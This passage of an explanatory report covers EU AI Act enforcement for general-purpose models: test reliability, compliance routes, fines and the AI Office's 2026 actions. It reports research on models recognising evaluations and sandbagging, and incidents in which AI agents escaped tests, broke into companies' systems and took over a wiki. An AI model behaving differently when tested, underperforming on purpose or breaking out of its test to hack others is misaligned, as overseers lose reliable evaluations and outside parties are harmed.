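Evidence from inside the models supports the main finding, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. A model's internal activity can therefore reflect the difference even when its output doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which a newer model identified tests more often than its predecessor when asked, but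 brought up the subject less often unprompted. A tester who only searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests could wrongly conclude that the newer model was less aware of them.

Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. The same paper cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested, and its safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also concluded that some models can alter their behaviour when they detect a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

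A tester cannot correct for this with a simple safety margin, because the error can go either way. A model might follow the rules more carefully in a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging). Or it might behave worse than usual because it has recognised that a simulation has no real consequences.

This is probably a minor problem in tests for made-up delivery dates, where unrepresentative test cases are likely to cause larger errors. It is much more serious in tests for loss of control, because those tests are meant to find out what a model would do when it does not expect anyone to check. Li and colleagues recommend that testers report how easily models can recognise a test alongside its results. Readers could then give less weight to good behaviour in an obvious simulation.

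### What each remedy can establish

No single remedy deals with all of these problems.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned records | Which model, instructions and settings produced a result | Whether the test was any good |
| Uncertainty reporting | Which failure rates are consistent with the data | Whether the test cases resemble real use |
| External testing | Whether people without a stake in the model get similar results | How the model behaves in products they did not test |
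| Tests in the context of use | How one product behaves with its own instructions, documents and tools | How the model behaves in other products |
| Monitoring after release | What is happening with real users, and whether it is changing | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for most of these. Signatories with systemic-risk models must ensure their evaluations are accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The chapter's examples of good practice include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, repeating runs under different conditions, and keeping test data out of training. Signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of sandbagging.

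Other providers have no equivalent standard, although the same practices would improve an ordinary claim about a model's tendency to make up facts. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more detail on how to design, build, run and document a test.

Versioned records are easy to keep, and the other remedies depend on them. A failure rate is of little use if nobody can say which model and instructions produced it. For a systemic-risk model, the Code requires signatories to consider widely used versions and the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, as well as the flagship. A company that builds on a model should also record its own system prompt, documents and tools, since the advice chatbot got worse when only its documents changed.

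A record becomes more useful when a change triggers a new test. Paul and Nandy propose software that repeats tests automatically when a company changes its prompts, reference documents or fine-tuning. The company must declare in advance how much deterioration it will accept:

required pass rate = the higher of (a minimum for the field) and (the documented rate − the tolerated drop)

Originally, 96.8% of the advice chatbot's answers contained no made-up content. If that rate could fall by at most two points and never below 90%, the chatbot would need to score at least 94.8%. After the rebuilds its rate was 92.9%, so it would have failed. The law specifies neither limit, but declaring them lets an auditor challenge them.

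In a trial on the chatbot, the software found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, and the work took 18 hours instead of 72. The trial covered only two systems, and a company could still choose generous limits. Paul and Nandy wrote with high-risk AI systems in mind, before the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for those systems. But a model provider could test its own updates in the same way.

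External testing is the best way to address doubts about the provider's motives. A provider that tests its own model chooses the definition, the test cases and which results to emphasise, and each choice can make the model look better without anyone lying. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which should make it harder for them to prepare a model for the next test. But if an outside evaluator uses an obvious simulation, the model can recognise the test, just as it can when the provider runs one.

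Tests in the context of use give the most relevant results for a particular product, and usually only the downstream provider can run them. The maker of the furniture shop's assistant can test it with real order records, its own instructions and the questions customers ask. For systemic-risk models, the Code requires signatories to test with tools and surrounding software that match what they expect customers to use, but signatories cannot foresee every product.

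Testers can also build realistic tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this only partly solves the problem, because the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected the results after they replaced several messages. Real conversations may also contain personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for using them.

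Monitoring after release examines real use instead of tests, but it can still miss a great deal if the sample is small. The advice chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and its operator reviewed 50 of them. Even if all 50 had been fine, the true failure rate could have been almost 6%, or about 700 bad answers a day. Combining several days of reviews would narrow the range, but only while the system stayed the same. The operator rebuilt the documents every week, so reviewers would have seen at most 350 answers from each version. Even if all 350 had been fine, the chatbot could still have given about 100 bad answers a day.

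Reviewers must also be able to recognise a failure. They can easily catch a made-up delivery date by checking the order record, but bad financial advice may look sensible until a customer loses money. A small downstream provider could reasonably keep a few hundred realistic questions, run them after every change, and have someone who knows the subject read a random sample of live answers.

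## How compliance is shown and enforced

A company can release a general-purpose AI model without the AI Office's approval. It chooses its own tests, writes its own documentation and decides whether it complies. The AI Office can check afterwards. Until August 2026 it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, but it can now demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine the provider.

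### Three ways to show compliance

Under Article 53(4), a provider can show that it meets its duties by following a harmonised standard or the Code of Practice, or by taking other adequate measures. Article 55 has the same rule for the extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk.

| Route | Legal effect | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, for the duties the standard covers | No |
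| Code of Practice | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption | Yes |
| Other adequate means | None until the Commission has assessed them | Yes |

Following a harmonised standard would give a provider the most protection, because the Commission would have to presume compliance unless it had evidence to the contrary.

The Code gives signatories a practical advantage. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate and says in its guidelines that it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments. Under Article 101, it must also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. But Article 53(4) lets providers rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so signatories may later have to revise their procedures to match the standard.

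A provider that uses neither has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are good enough. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with the Code's and explains the differences. A provider that refuses to sign the Code may therefore still have to answer questions based on it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office took this approach in its first requests for information, expecting providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

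### Who signed and who refused

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft and IBM also signed in 2025. The European Commission counts most providers of the most advanced models as signatories.

Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting that the copyright rules overreached and that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. xAI therefore has to show another way that it meets its documentation and copyright duties.

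As Meta said, the Code contains details missing from the Act, such as the 14-day limit for answering downstream providers, but they bind only companies that sign. Its complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, since a company that refuses the Code knows less about what the Commission will accept.

Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers that don't sign the voluntary Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission's reason is that it knows less about how those companies work. This is sensible supervision, but it puts some pressure on providers to sign.

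### From questions to fines

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. National authorities cannot fine a model provider under this chapter, but they can ask the Commission to act.

The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice". It may turn to its formal powers when talks are not enough.

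| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Require documentation and other information | The information is needed to assess compliance |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or have independent experts test it | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the provider to comply, or to reduce a systemic risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
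| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission does not have to take every step in each case. For instance, it could fine a provider without first testing its model if the provider never published a training-content summary.

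Before it requests measures, the Commission may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Settling is quicker than litigation, but its value depends on how specific the promises are. "We will improve our security" would be almost impossible to enforce, whereas a promise to test every new model in an environment with no internet connection would be easy to check.

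The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, since 3% would be only €6 million. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion. The limit is 4% of turnover under EU data protection law and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

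Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or access to a model, but this seems to be a mistake. Article 101(1) applies the full 3% or €15 million to those failures, as well as to misleading answers. The lower figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. A provider therefore could not lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach.

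According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request to a company that misses its first deadline, and the company risks a fine for not replying only if it ignores the second request.

Losing access to the EU market would cost some companies much more than a fine, but recalling an open model would achieve little.

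### What the Commission can demand when it tests a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026 (European Commission, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

To evaluate a model, the Commission decides what access it needs and sets a deadline. It can request access through an API, as well as access to the source code, the parameters and the servers that run the model. It can request as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can also specify how fast the model must respond, so that a provider cannot delay the tests with a slow connection.

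With this access, evaluators could inspect and change what happens inside a model to look for signs that it has recognised a test, which may not show in its answers. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which keeps the test questions secret.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or it can directly appoint members of the Act's Scientific Panel. To judge an expert's independence, it looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

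The check on contracts could be difficult to apply. Christoph says very few people are qualified to test the most advanced models, and many of them gained their experience testing models for the companies that make them. The regulation requires the Commission only to consider such contracts, so it can still appoint these experts. Excluding them all would leave few people who know how to do the work, but appointing someone who hopes for another contract from the same company would make the result less credible.

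### The provider's right to reply

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The response can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can ask for an extension if it gives good reasons before the deadline.

Once the provider has the findings, it can see the documents they mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers and experts may see the whole file unredacted, and they may not share it with the provider's staff. The lawyers can therefore check whether the Commission has overlooked anything that helps the provider, without exposing a rival's confidential documents to its engineers.

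If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032. If it sent a request about the breach on 1 March 2030, it would have until 2035, and further steps could extend this to 2037 at the latest. This period pauses while a case about the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel,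 reduce or increase a fine.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

A company that builds on a model often learns about a breach before the AI Office does. Article 89(2) gives it the right to complain if it believes the model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company fills in a form in any official EU language, shows why it counts as a downstream provider, gives its reasons and attaches evidence where it can.

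If the small company with the CV tool asks its supplier which EU languages the model handles worst and never gets an answer, it could send the AI Office its request, the date of the request and the documentation it received. It should base the complaint on Article 53, not on the Code's 14-day limit.

The company has to give its name, which may put it off complaining about a supplier it depends on. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives it documents for proceedings accepts that the accused provider may get access to them, subject to the rules on secrets. The provider might also easily trace a complaint about one unanswered email back to the company.

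A company that complains also has no guarantee of a quick result, because neither Article 89 nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for acting on a complaint. The Commission must let the company comment before dropping any proceedings it opened because of the complaint.

Employees and others who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. They may be the only people outside management who know that the provider left a bad result out of its documentation.

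The European Commission has also opened a complaint tool for the public, but it covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not models. The cookery writer who suspects that a company ignored her opt-out has no dedicated channel for complaining about the model, because she is neither a downstream provider nor an employee. She can still go to court or, if the company signed the Copyright chapter, use its complaints procedure.

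### One regulator for the model and the chatbot

Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office has supervised most systems that providers build on their own models, so it checks both OpenAI's model documentation and whether ChatGPT tells people they are talking to an AI. If another company builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority usually supervises that chatbot.

Some faults are easier to trace when one authority supervises both the model and the software around it. If ChatGPT gave biased advice, the same officials could examine whether the model or the software caused it, without requesting the model's file from another authority. The drawback is that two similar chatbots may have different supervisors, who could interpret the same rule differently.

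A company that provides both a model and a system also faces a higher maximum fine for prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts this maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### The first four months

In the months before its powers took effect, the Commission could ask to test a model but could not require it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried European officials. Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model.

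In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before going public, according to a report on Euronext.

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. A spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Euractiv, questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered earlier informal questions on the subject, while questions about security went to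 a smaller group of developers of the most advanced models.

Those developers had to explain how they protected their models from theft by people or AI. The AI Office also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some developers did not get these questions because the office had already been in close contact with them.

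On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but he did not announce any plan to do so.

On 9 October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not identify, had received requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) also reports her saying that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day on incidents in which companies lost control of models, and on whether people can still monitor the newest ones.

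On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

In November, the Commission sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises the request in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

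As of early December 2026, these requests were the only formal steps the Commission was publicly known to have taken against model providers. It had not announced any evaluations under Article 92, corrective measures or fines.

That is not unusually slow. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case, against the social network X, within months of the rules applying to large platforms in August 2023, but did not fine X until December 2025. Christoph argues that the early cases still mattered, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

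### Did the break-ins breach the Act?

The Commission may struggle to fine anyone over the break-ins themselves. Lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the Act does not cover the break-ins because it exempts research and testing. OpenAI's position looks stronger because, by its account, it had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

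The exemption would help a provider less if the model was already on sale when the test took place. The provider already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks by then, and a badly isolated test could be evidence that it had not done so. The Commission can also ask what a company learned from an incident with an unreleased model and whether it applied those lessons to the models it sells. That is probably why the November questions covered changes in safety practices as well as the incidents.

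OpenAI later also filed an incident report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was unclear whether any reporting deadline applied. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so an agent that ignores its instructions but does no damage may fall outside it, although regulators would want to know about the behaviour before it causes damage.

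OpenAI reported anyway. A company that is unsure has good reason to do the same, since a late report could itself be a breach.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. When enforcement began, 71 people worked in the two units most relevant here, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models. Politis reports that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to these two units in 2027.

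That is roughly two people for each company that received a request in August, and the same staff also deal with complaints and chatbots. A single Model Report can contain results from dozens of tests. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030.

The Scientific Panel adds some expertise, but most of its 60 members also work at universities. They serve for two years at a time and include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

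Staff numbers matter less if the AI Office chooses its cases well. Checking whether a company has published a training-content summary takes minutes, and a missing list of domains is easy to prove. Cases about systemic risk need specialists, because the Commission would have to show that a company's own judgement of an acceptable risk was wrong.

### Checking what companies report

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA argue that this is the system's weak point. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' statements, including their compute figures and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers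 including Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

Verification does not mean repeating everything. Suppose a company reports 50 test results and five of them are seriously misleading. If the AI Office picks ten of the 50 at random and reruns them, the chance that it misses all five is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

It would therefore include at least one of the misleading results 69% of the time, or about 93% of the time with 20 reruns. A company that knew this would have good reason to report accurately, especially since supplying misleading information can lead to the full fine.

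Reruns cannot reveal a test that the company ran but left out, and whistleblowers are more useful for finding those. A different result does not prove dishonesty, since a model's answers vary with wording and settings. Reruns also cannot confirm how much compute went into training.

### The companies' case for cooperation

Companies mostly argue for clear rules and a regulator that talks to them before making threats. In July 2025, more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties for two years because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. The Digital Omnibus later delayed the rules only for high-risk systems.

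There is a good argument for cooperation. Many of the duties depend on words such as "adequate" and "state of the art", so a company that asks the AI Office what it expects is more likely to comply than one that waits for a penalty. Safety staff may also describe a problem more openly if they do not expect their account to appear in a case against their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the July incidents before telling the public.

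Companies also need some protection against changing expectations. A provider that followed the Code carefully should not face a fine merely because the AI Office now prefers a different kind of test. Binding commitments and published decisions would help, since other companies could see what the Commission had accepted. When talks are private, other companies have to guess, including smaller providers that cannot afford to send lawyers to Brussels.

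Cooperation has worked best when the Commission could back it with enforcement. Providers published few training-content summaries until the date for fines approached, and some of the companies that received the August copyright requests had ignored informal questions. The Commission's preference for talking first is reasonable, provided that companies believe enforcement will follow if talks fail.
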